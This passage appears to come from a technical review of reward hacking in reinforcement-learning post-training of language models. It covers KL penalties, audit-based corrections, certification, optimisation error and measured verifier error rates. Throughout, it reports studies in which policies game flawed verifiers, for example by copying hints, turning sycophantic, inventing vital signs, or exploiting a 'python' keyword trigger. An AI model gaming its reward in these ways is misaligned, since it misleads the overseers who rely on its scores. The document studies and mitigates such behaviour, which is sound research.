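Penalties computed from the policy and the verifier are subject to the same limit. A KL penalty restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues bound how much the probability of hacks can change under such a penalty. For a policy that starts at π_ref with a pass rate of 0.5, the bound is 0.5/√β, so guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 requires a β of at least 25. When scores lie between 0 and 1, a penalty that strong barely lets the policy change.

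In another simulation, tuning a penalty on the size of the reward gradient only changed which notion of correctness benefited. Each run was evaluated under both labellings. Without the penalty, training reduced hacks and preserved correct responses at every recorded time under one labelling, and at none under the other. With the strongest penalty, the share of recorded times meeting both conditions fell to zero under the first labelling and rose under the second, but stayed below 25%.

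### Knowledge that breaks the argument

The strongest assumption is that any notion of correctness consistent with the verdicts could be the true one. But the record contains the text of both programs, and a reviewer who knows what a median is can read them and reject a labelling that marks program B right and program A wrong. Monitoring may therefore still be useful despite these limits, but a monitor's guarantee has to come from knowledge that connects the content of a response to its correctness.

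*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) finds verifier errors without human labels. It rewrites a reference answer using a rule that preserves its meaning, so if a verifier rejects the result, that must be a false negative. It also uses rules that change the meaning, in which case any acceptance must be a false positive. The paper collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifier implementations this way, using only ordinary processors. The method can find only errors that its rewriting rules produce, and a trained policy may find others.

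To be sure of reducing hacks (wrong responses that pass the verifier) without also reducing correct responses, we need some information about which passing responses are wrong, not just how many. Suppose passing responses fall into five equally common kinds, and exactly one kind is wrong. If we don't know which, an update is certain to reduce hacks only if it makes all five kinds rarer, including the four that are correct.

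Moya and colleagues also hold the verifier fixed. If someone adds a test with a list of even length, program B fails it, and the record distinguishes B from program A. But whoever wrote the test had to know the list's correct median, so the new information came from outside the verifier.

The monitor still fails without the assumption of no false negatives, because the swapped labellings remain possible. Dropping the assumption also weakens any guarantee that fewer hacks mean more correct responses. On the median task, true value fell by 0.12 during training. Program A accounted for 0.02 of that loss and program D, a correct program that the suite rejects, for 0.10, so an analysis that assumes no false negatives would miss most of it.

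### Correcting training with audits

An audit determines r* for a response that has passed the verifier. A simple way to use audits is to subtract from each update λ times the gradient of the probability of the audited hacks, where λ sets the strength of the correction. This raw correction makes the audited hacks less likely, but it can also lower the pass rate and the probability of correct responses, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses.

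Moya and colleagues therefore propose a projected correction, which removes the part of the correction that points along the verifier's own gradient. The pass rate then grows as fast as it would without the correction, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct responses. The rates of change below are for the starting point of the small example, with every hack audited and λ = 3.

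| Update | Correct | Hacked | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| With raw correction | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| With projected correction | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.10 |

The projected correction reduces hacks here only if λ is above about 2.2. Below that, the verifier's reward still pushes them up.

A theorem extends this from one moment to a whole training run. If the audits cover every hack the policy might write, the hacked share after time t is at most

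e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D/4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)),

where D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's reward pushes the hacked share up, and κ is a lower limit on how effectively the correction pushes it down. With D = 0.2 and λκ = 1, the bound settles at 0.05. But κ can't stay constant while hacks disappear. The gradient of their probability shrinks in proportion to that probability, so the correction weakens as they get rarer. A lower target for the hacked share therefore requires a smaller κ, and the theorem doesn't show that hacks decay exponentially to zero.

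Auditing every passing response also reveals r* for the whole training batch, since rejected responses are wrong by assumption. With λ = 1, the raw correction then turns the update into the gradient of correctness. Partial auditing can produce the same update on average. If reviewers audit a random quarter of the passing responses, an audited hack can count as 1 − 4 = −3 and every other passing response as 1. A hack then averages 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0, which is its true reward. Partial auditing adds noise, which grows as audits become rarer, and the average is wrong for any kind of response that reviewers never audit.

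The language-model experiment used the small model Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing digits with pairs of digits and asked the model to apply it to six digits, which gives a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO on 320 responses. The table gives percentages on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

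| Training | Passing responses audited | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With raw correction | all | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| With projected correction | all | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With raw correction | a quarter | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| With projected correction | a quarter | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Labels are clearly needed, but the evidence for projection is weak. Projection did make learning faster. Under full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% with the raw correction. By the end, however, the raw correction did at least as well. The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, using the reweighted rewards directly.

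When a quarter of passing responses were audited, the projected method used only 72 audits per run. That number probably depends on the task's design, which made copying the hint an easy and recognisable hack. A policy with hundreds of unrelated ways to cheat would need audits that cover each of them.

### Which responses to label

*How to post-train on a surrogate* shows how the choice of labelled responses affects training against a recalibrated verifier v′. If the labelled responses come from a distribution ρ and training uses a KL penalty of strength β, the loss on the penalised objective is at most

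(C/2β) · Var_ρ(v′ − r*).

To define the coverage factor C, take the ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under ρ. C is the largest such ratio over all responses and all policies on the path from the trained policy to the ideal one. With β = 0.1, C = 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the bound is 0.02. This bound is for the penalised objective, and as with other such guarantees, converting it to a bound on the true value J adds another term.

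Nobody knows the path in advance, because it depends on r*. The paper therefore considers every reward function within a certain distance of the current verifier. For each response, it takes the highest probability that the response could have after training on any of these functions. Scaling these maxima so that they add up to 1 gives the envelope distribution, which has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any ρ. That factor equals the sum of the maxima before scaling.

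To sample from the envelope, people first train a policy against the uncorrected verifier. They then draw responses from this policy and keep each with a probability that is higher for responses the policy rarely writes. Labels therefore go to responses that training would favour, including those that exploit the verifier. If every response is extremely rare, as with long texts, the probabilities of keeping them can be almost equal, and the envelope is close to the trained policy's output. The paper finds that reweighting responses this way matters when the verifier overrates different bad responses to different degrees.

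A simple model shows how much the choice of ρ can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the verifier overrates 100 bad responses that together make up 0.1% of the reference policy's output, and a label corrects the verifier only on the response it belongs to. Labelling about 1,540 responses sampled from the envelope is enough to correct all 100 with 95% probability. With 71,000 labelled responses from the reference policy, there is still a 95% chance that about 12 or more remain uncorrected. In practice, a label usually also gives information about similar responses, which would reduce both numbers.

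The paper's sycophancy experiment resembles this model. A language model answered 58 trivia questions after the user expressed belief in a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The language model's error rate was 3.1% before training and 37.7% after training against this judge. The error rate after training was still above 33% with 256 labels on the language model's own answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 envelope labels.

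In a second experiment, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and its judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure. Another language model rewrote the judge's criteria after seeing eight labelled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
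| Trained after labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope labels prevented the damage, but training improved quality by only 0.007. The quality score came from a language model rather than physicians.

The bound depends on r* lying within the chosen distance of the verifier, which people usually can't check, according to the paper. For scores between 0 and 1, they can choose a distance large enough to include every possible r*, but the coverage factor may then be very large. If the verifier may overrate any response by 1 and β is 0.1, the factor can approach e^10, or about 22,000, for long texts. Keeping the bound below 0.05 would then require errors with a standard deviation below 0.0007.

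Labels can also come from comparisons over several rounds of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a human-written reward function and learns a correction to add to it. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward, and a labeller compares its runs with those of a reference policy. By default, the method assumes that the original reward is too high on the runs people dislike, so the correction mostly lowers scores.

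A variant of the method provably has cumulative regret, the true value lost over all T rounds, that grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The theorem requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons to follow the Bradley–Terry model. The variant must also switch to the pair of policies whose comparison is most informative whenever comparing the default pair would give too little information.

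The experiments omit this switch because finding such a pair is intractable for complex rewards, so the regret bound doesn't apply to them. A separate theorem guarantees that the simpler method's trained policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy. But it assumes noiseless comparisons, and the experiments used simulated noisy ones. In simulations of traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small grid world, the method matched or beat every alternative given the same number of comparisons. In the insulin task, however, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

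### Certifying a finished policy

All these methods use labels to improve training. To certify the result, people can freeze the policy, draw passing responses from it independently and audit each one. If a share q of the policy's passing responses is wrong, an audit of n responses finds no error with probability (1 − q)^n. For q = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. So if an audit of about 300 responses finds no error, people can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the policy's passing responses are wrong.

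The certificate needs no coverage assumption because the audited responses come from the policy being certified. Keeping the error term below 0.05 takes about 120,000 error-free labels on reference responses when the coverage coefficient is 100, but only 59 on responses from the final policy.

| Wrong responses found | Labels to certify at most 5% | Labels to certify at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
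| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The auditors must choose a row before they start. If they extend the sample after finding an error, or repeat the audit until one comes out clean, the confidence is lower than 95%. A strict plan will also fail many good policies. A policy with an error share of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of showing no errors in 299 labels. If auditors test 100 checkpoints and then choose among the clean ones, they need 757 labels per checkpoint for all 100 certificates to hold at once with 95% confidence.

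Measuring the pass rate requires no labels. If a policy passes on 90% of 10,000 fresh prompts and 299 audited responses are all correct, its true value is at least 0.878 with 90% confidence. The certificate limits FP(π̂) to 0.01 in the bound on the optimality gap, but it does not limit FN(π*), which measures how often the verifier rejects correct responses from the best policy.

The sampled responses must also come from the prompts and procedure that people will use. A system that retries until a response passes needs its own audit, because its accepted responses tend to be wrong more often than those from single attempts.

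The certificate no longer holds after further training. If 1% of a policy's responses are accepted errors, the rate can be 5% in a new policy whose KL divergence from the original is only 0.04. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier of reasoning steps became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on, but they note that nobody has directly measured how much audits of fixed outputs understate the errors a policy can exploit. A team that uses the audit labels to correct the policy needs a new sample to certify the corrected version.

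Finally, the certificate's reliability depends on the auditor's accuracy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reviewers examined 2,821 programs that had passed the training tests but failed a larger suite. The larger suite had rejected some correct programs because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or resource limits. As the reviewers revised their written rules, the share they counted as truly wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. Such false alarms make certification harder. If an auditor wrongly flags 1% of correct responses, a perfect policy would pass all 299 audits only 5% of the time.

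Missed errors are more dangerous because they make the certified error share too low. If the auditor overlooks half of the wrong responses at random, a clean audit of 299 responses certifies an error share of 2% instead of 1%. If the auditor misses the same errors as the verifier, a larger sample doesn't help. For example, a longer test suite that still contains no even list would pass program B every time.

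## Whether training reaches the verifier's optimum

The bounds so far leave the optimisation error ε_opt, the middle term of the three-term decomposition, unspecified, and many theorems assume that it is small. Its size depends on the training algorithm. A policy can get stuck well below the verifier's optimum even when the algorithm has exact gradients and the starting model already writes good responses fairly often.

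### How a good response gets crowded out

Plain policy gradient, the method on which GRPO builds, moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the verifier value fastest. If each response to a prompt has its own adjustable score, or logit, the logit of response y grows at the rate

π(y) · (v(y) − J_v(π)).

The factor v(y) − J_v(π) is positive for responses that score above the policy's current average. The factor π(y) is larger for responses the policy already writes often, so a common response with a decent score can gain probability faster than a rare one with a perfect score.

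Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, illustrate this with a best, a middling and a bad kind of response. Their rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 1, 0.9 and 0. Suppose the policy initially produces them 5%, 45% and 50% of the time, and the verifier scores all three correctly. Training time below is the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate.

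| Training time | Share of best response | Verifier value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.4% | 0.90 |
| 1,030 | 52% | 0.95 |

The policy quickly learns to avoid the bad response, mostly by writing the middling one. The average score is then about 0.9. The best response scores only 0.1 above that and the policy hardly ever writes it, so its logit barely moves and the verifier value stays flat for most of the run. If the best response starts with a probability of 1% and the middling one with 49%, the best response's probability falls to about one in 3,000, and the verifier value takes about 35,000 units of time to reach 0.95.

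Huang and colleagues, in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be exponentially bad. They measure coverage by C_base, the average number of draws from the base model needed to see a top-scoring response. For any ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with a single prompt and C_base of at most 6. Before plain policy gradient reaches a verifier gap of ε on this problem, it passes through a policy that needs about e^(c/√ε) draws to produce a top-scoring response, for some constant c. The number of training steps is at least of the same exponential order. Best-of-N finds a top-scoring response 99% of the time with 26 draws from the base model.

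A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't help, because the theorem holds for every penalty strength. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the base model to come within ε of the optimum. A penalty weak enough to allow that has no real effect until the best response has already become exponentially rare.

### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to penalise distance from a recent version of the policy. Training runs in rounds, and each round starts by making the current policy the new reference. If every round reaches the optimum of its penalised objective, the policy after T rounds is

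π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(T · v(y)/β).

The share of top-scoring responses then never falls, and the verifier gap is at most β · ln(C_base)/T. In the three-response example with β = 1, the best response reaches a share of one half after 22 rounds.

Real rounds are only approximate. Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same rate if each round ends within a KL divergence of

1 / (64 · C_base · T² · ln(eT))

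from its target. For most prompts, every policy along the way then writes top-scoring responses at least half as often as the base model does. This tolerance is very strict. With C_base = 20 and β = 1, a guaranteed gap of 0.05 takes 74 rounds, each accurate to about 3 × 10^−8.

Gradient ascent can provably meet the tolerance when the policy trains only a single linear layer on top of fixed features and the verifier's score is linear in the same features. The number of steps is then of order C_base · B³/ε³, up to logarithms, where B bounds the scale of the features and weights. This is a large improvement on an exponential number of steps. But Huang and colleagues note that training recipes often take only one to four gradient steps per round, which is unlikely to meet such a tolerance, so the theorem supports the idea of resetting more than it supports existing recipes.

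Resets also weaken the KL penalty's protection against verifier errors. By the formula for π_T, ten exact rounds at β = 0.1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.01. In the earlier example with one overrated response, going from one round to ten lowers the true value from 0.84 to 0.04. The penalty keeps each round's policy close to the previous one, but nothing keeps the final policy close to the responses on which people checked the verifier.

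### A guarantee with finite data

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a bound that accounts for sampling as well. Their method, GGPO, uses the fact that at the optimum of a KL-penalised objective, the adjusted score

v(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

is the same for every response to a prompt. GGPO draws a group of responses to each prompt and trains the policy to reduce the differences between their adjusted scores. It also resets the reference periodically.

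For pass-or-fail verifiers, the theorem guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_v(π*) − J_v(π̂) ≤ ε + (fitting error).

This is the middle bracket of the decomposition. Training for more rounds and on more fresh prompts reduces ε but doesn't remove the fitting error, which has three sources.

| Source | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Representation, α | No policy in the class fits the round's target exactly |
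| Optimisation, ξ | Training stops short of the best fit to the sampled responses |
| Loss cover, η | A finite set of loss functions stands in for an infinite class |

The proof combines α, ξ and η into the sum 4α + 2ξ + 9η. If the final policy's probabilities stay within a fixed factor of those of the policy that supplied the samples, the fitting error grows as T² times this sum. Doubling the number of rounds, T, therefore requires fits about four times as accurate to keep the same error. Under a weaker condition on the ratios between the two policies' probabilities, the fitting error includes another term that shrinks more slowly as the fits improve.

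The theorem also requires the initial policy to cover π*, meaning that on every prompt π* passes the verifier at most C⋆ times as often as the initial policy does. Best-of-K sampling from the initial policy meets this condition with C⋆ = K, so the trained policy's single responses can come close to the verifier value of best-of-K. The number of scored responses needed grows polynomially with C⋆, the response length and 1/ε. When the verifier is flawed, coverage still depends on how often responses pass, not on how often they are correct. On the median task, program B therefore contributes as much to coverage as an equally common correct program would.

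The theorem describes extremely slow training because it requires β to be at least 2H + 1 for responses of up to H tokens. With H = 1,000, each exact round multiplies the odds of passing by only 1.0005, so raising the pass rate from 10% to 95% takes about 10,300 rounds. The paper's experiments instead used β = 0.01 and ran for 8,000 updates, resetting the reference every 160, or about 50 periods. Zhang and Zhang also state that the theorem doesn't show that AdamW, their optimiser, makes ξ small.

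The experiments still suggest that resets matter. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.6% with resets and 33.0% with a fixed reference. Resets probably help by making the target easier to reach rather than by improving it. At β = 0.01, a single exact round would multiply the odds of passing by e^100, so the fixed target was already close to perfect on any prompt the model could solve occasionally. GGPO gives less weight to correct responses whose probability has already grown a lot relative to the reference, and may even lower their probability. A reset removes this imbalance.

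### How verifier error bends the path

A verifier's errors also change the direction of every update along the way. The gradient of the true value averages r*(x, y) · ∇ln π(y | x) over the policy's own responses, and training puts v in place of r*. If the length of ∇ln π(y | x) never exceeds G, the resulting error in the gradient, its bias, satisfies

‖∇J_v(π) − ∇J(π)‖ ≤ G · E[|v(x, y) − r*(x, y)|], with y drawn from π.

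No coverage coefficient appears because the policy being trained supplies the samples. If the norm of the bias is smaller than that of ∇J, a small enough gradient step raises the true value.

On the median task with one logit per program, G is at most √2. Before training, the suite misgrades 30% of programs, so the length of the bias is at most 0.42. The bias actually has length 0.22 and ∇J has length 0.26, and the true value rises about 70% as fast as it would with an exact verifier. At the trained policy in the table, the bias has length 0.29 and ∇J has length 0.28, and a further step lowers the true value.

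The bound guarantees little on a plateau, where ∇J is short. In the three-response example at time 500, ∇J has length about 0.002, so the bound guarantees progress only if the average disagreement between v and r* is below about 0.14%. For language models, G can also be large, because ln π(y | x) is a sum over all the tokens of a response.

### Errors that help and errors that stall

A bias in the gradient need not slow learning. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on policy gradient and find that some are harmless and some helpful. The three-response example shows both help and harm if we vary the middling response's true reward and its score. The best and bad responses keep their correct scores of 1 and 0, and the starting shares are unchanged.

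| True reward of middling response | Its verifier score | Time until the best response reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,030 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,030 |

Training is about 60 times faster if the verifier scores a response worth 0.9 as worthless, because the policy no longer moves toward that response. It is about 25 times slower if the verifier scores a response worth 0.5 as 0.9, even though the verifier still ranks all three responses correctly. This second error doesn't cause reward hacking, since the true value rises from 0.28 to 0.50 and then stays there.

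The helpful error lowers the policy's true value early in training. At time 10, the policy trained on the wrong score has a true value of 0.51, compared with 0.83 for the policy trained on correct scores, and it doesn't overtake that policy until about time 20. The accurate verifier is therefore better for short training runs.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their theorem assumes that the responses share no features. If learning the middling response also makes the best one more likely, the policy's attraction to the middling response may do no harm, but if it makes the best one less likely, the policy may never reach it. Shang and colleagues also identify errors that usually don't matter, such as a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, or a wrong score for a response that the policy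 almost never writes.

In a language-model test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing credit led it to learn both. But when the model started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work, and in some unequal cases half credit succeeded where all-or-nothing credit failed.

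Scoring individual steps can help a great deal when success is rare. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles in which a solver program scored each move. In Sudoku, only correct entries in the cells that the solver would fill next earned full credit, and other correct entries earned nothing extra. As a test of correctness, this reward misgrades many good moves. Yet the model trained with it solved 80.6% of puzzles, compared with 29.0% for the model trained using GRPO with an exact check of the finished grid.

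Since the same network can reach 80.6%, the GRPO run had an optimisation error of at least 0.52 with a perfect verifier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores, because the solver also helped choose moves during training and the two methods used different amounts of computation.

All this makes it hard to judge a verifier by its accuracy alone. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the gains with the reward models' ranking accuracy. A modified accuracy measure, which ignores ranking mistakes when the worse responses score below the policy's average, usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy did. But its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative for some models. Another reward model supplied the "true" reward, so the comparisons are themselves somewhat uncertain.

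### A small optimisation error is neither necessary nor sufficient

A policy that has not reached the verifier's optimum can have a higher true value than the optimum. In the example with one overrated response, the verifier's optimum has a true value of 0. Plain policy gradient with one logit per response raises the true value to 0.89 by about time 75. The true value then stays near 0.9, the best possible, for about 60 million units of time, because the overrated response starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. During this plateau the verifier gap is 0.1 and the optimality gap is close to zero. Closing the verifier gap would lower the true value by 0.9.

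In this case, the stalling that kept training from reaching the best response in the three-response example keeps it from reaching the worst one. Unlike early stopping, this protection requires no decision about when to stop, but it is unreliable because responses in a language model share parameters. Training on common responses can therefore make a rare, overrated one more likely even if the policy has never sampled it.

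A small verifier gap also does not ensure a high true value. Suppose three training procedures start from the same policy on the median task and each stop at a pass rate of 98%.

| Training procedure | Pass rate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, one logit per program | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Exact rounds with reference resets | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| The run in the original table | 0.98 | 0.28 |

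As in the earlier analysis of the hacked share, plain policy gradient favours program A because A starts more common than B, but shared parameters can favour B instead. Exact rounds keep A and B in their original proportions. The verifier gap is 0.02 in every row, while the optimality gap ranges from 0.14 to 0.72.

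## Error rates measured in real verifiers, and what the bounds then say

The bounds on the optimality gap use the share of responses that a verifier misgrades. Some published figures on verifier error report this share, but others report the share of benchmark tasks that have flawed tests. The share of flawed tasks cannot be used in the bounds, because a flawed test may misgrade nearly every response to its task or hardly any.

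### Errors per response

The rates that Gupta and Joshi collect mostly fit the earlier contrast between brittle rule-based checkers and lenient language-model judges. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7–14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One exception to the contrast is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, so the model may accept a different share of a policy's own mistakes.

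*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports error rates for the test suites in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Of the base model's programs that pass these tests, 15.3% fail a second suite of about 100 tests per problem. During training, programs that passed the original tests but failed the second suite made up about 8.8% of the policy's output. Reviewers judged 48% of them to be truly wrong, so the false-positive mass is about 4.2%. The original tests also reject about 1.4% of the programs that pass the second suite.

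### The bounds at these rates

The next table puts these rates into the bounds. It assumes that half of the reference policy's responses to every prompt are correct, which turns the 4.2% for MBPP into a false-positive rate of 8.4%. For rule-based checkers, it combines the 99% figure with a false-negative rate of 14%, which implies a false-positive rate of 0.87%. The comparison policy π* is the reference policy restricted to its correct responses, so FN(π*) equals the false-negative rate ρ₋ and the coverage bound becomes

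ρ₋ + √(Ĉ · FP(π_ref)) + ε_opt.

The optimisation error ε_opt is 0.05 throughout.

| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Uniform bound | Coverage bound at Ĉ = 2 | Coverage bound at Ĉ = 10 | Ĉ at which it reaches 1 | Gap if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers, mathematics | 0.87% | 14% | 2.05 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 151 | 0.059 |
| MBPP tests | 8.4% | 1.4% | 2.05 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 21 | 0.055 |
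| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.05 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 31 | 0.085 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.05 | 0.79 | 1.51 | 3.7 | 0.100 |

A bound of 1 or more is vacuous, so the uniform bound is of no use for any of these verifiers.

The coverage bound depends on how far training moves the policy. If half of the reference policy's responses pass, filtering gives a coefficient of 2, and all four bounds are still below 1. But small changes multiply over a long response. If training shifts each token's probabilities independently, with a coefficient of 1.01 per token, the coefficient for 500 tokens is 1.01^500, or about 145. Only the bound for rule-based checkers is then below 1, at 0.98.

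A weaker base model raises the bound. If only 10% of its answers are correct, the bound for the language-model verifier exceeds 1 even for plain filtering. The bound isn't too pessimistic in this case, since 78% of the answers that survive the filter are wrong.

The last column gives much smaller numbers because it assumes random errors. A test suite's errors are fixed, so the 0.055 for MBPP isn't a guarantee.

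### Leaky tests during training

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests whether a policy learns to exploit natural false positives. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the second, larger suite in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps. The study preregistered its analysis and the largest loss it would count as harmless, 1.5 percentage points.

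The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the larger suite. On 292 held-out tasks graded by the larger suite, the policy trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points worse, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. False positives made up 14.5% of the passing programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, but this difference was within the error. In the two replications, the share was flat for Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly for deepseek-coder-1.3b.

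Runs of 800 steps with the two replication models didn't show growth either. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a fairly small rise, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing one of about four points.

The coverage bound is far too loose for this policy. The bound that uses errors on the policy's own responses needs no coverage coefficient, and on the training tasks it is 0.014 + 0.042 + 0.05, or about 0.11.

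Several findings help explain why the errors did not spread. GRPO gives a false positive and a correct program in the same group the same weight, so it does not directly favour either. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the untrained models' false positives already contained the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. There was also no single trick to learn, since on the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that reviewers confirmed as wrong were different. A wrong program for one task earns no reward on another, which probably limits how far training can spread it.

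The result doesn't show that leaky tests are harmless. Both sets of runs improved by only about two points on the held-out tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen policy trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse, but the deepseek models showed the opposite.

The study also found a way to locate the errors before training with little compute. It drew 16 programs per task from the base model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. The 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of all false positives, so repairing a few suites could remove many of them.

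### Comparison with an exact oracle

Arunkumar and colleagues study a task on which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the tool used and the user's role. A model states the decision and cites the features that explain it. The program checks all 124,416 possible requests to find every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true reward compares the cited features with these sets and penalises omissions and irrelevant citations.

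The study then built flawed verifiers and audited them before training. The selection error is the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The signed error is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward, and a verifier is optimistic if this is positive. The study trained 4-billion-parameter policies against each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. The table gives the mean where there were two runs.

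| Verifier | Mean absolute error | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.871 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.629 | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks whether cited features suffice | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.653 |
| Penalises omissions only | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.156 | 0.143 | 0.663 |
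| Confuses related features | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.825 |

A verifier's mean absolute error is a poor predictor of how much it harms the policy. The verifier that checks only the decision has by far the largest error, yet the policy trained with it ended slightly above the one trained with a verifier whose error was 0.090. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so all responses in the group got the same score in 137 of the 150 steps. The policy learned nothing in those steps, so it stagnated but hardly got worse.

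The two verifiers that ignore irrelevant citations have smaller errors, but a policy can exploit them by citing more features. In one run against the sufficiency check, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. Citing more features works on every request, unlike a wrong program that passes the tests of only one MBPP task.

Selection error predicts damage better, especially when combined with the sign of the error. In the original experiments, damage was roughly proportional to selection error times the share of steps that gave a learning signal. For the same value of this product, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The audit also corrected an informal guess by Arunkumar and colleagues, who expected the policy to hack a language-model judge because the judge's scores were too high at the start. The judge's selection error was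 only 0.090, and its signed error in the audit was slightly negative. In a single run, the policy trained against it reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact verifier.

The size of the loss did not replicate. The sufficiency check lowered true reward by 0.218 in the original experiments, but by 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with a different implementation. Seven of those ten losses exceeded two standard errors. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters and numerical precision, and none accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore be used to flag a verifier as dangerous, but not yet to predict how much true reward a policy will lose.

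### Whether structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. They argue that the structure determines whether training slows down, stalls or collapses, and the rate determines how much is lost in each case.

When one study flipped the rewards on 40% of its questions at random, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. By contrast, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a verifier that accepted responses containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because the policy gained too little from it.

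Other results fit less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the flips affected 30% of questions. In the oracle experiments, misreading each feature 15% of the time did about as much harm as the sufficiency check, although the misreadings were random. With ten features, this rate corrupts about 80% of responses. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects across studies, because the models and budgets differ too much to compare effect sizes.

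Their conclusion would also be nearly circular if people could recognise an exploitable error only after a policy had exploited it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, offer a test that people can run before training. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using the reward model Robometer, which scores camera images of each attempt. Success rose by 10.2 points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's exact signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6, which is within the error.

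Beforehand, Robometer had an 85% chance of scoring a random success above a random failure. Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot made little progress, but when the failure was an attempt at the wrong drawer, the chance was only 54%.

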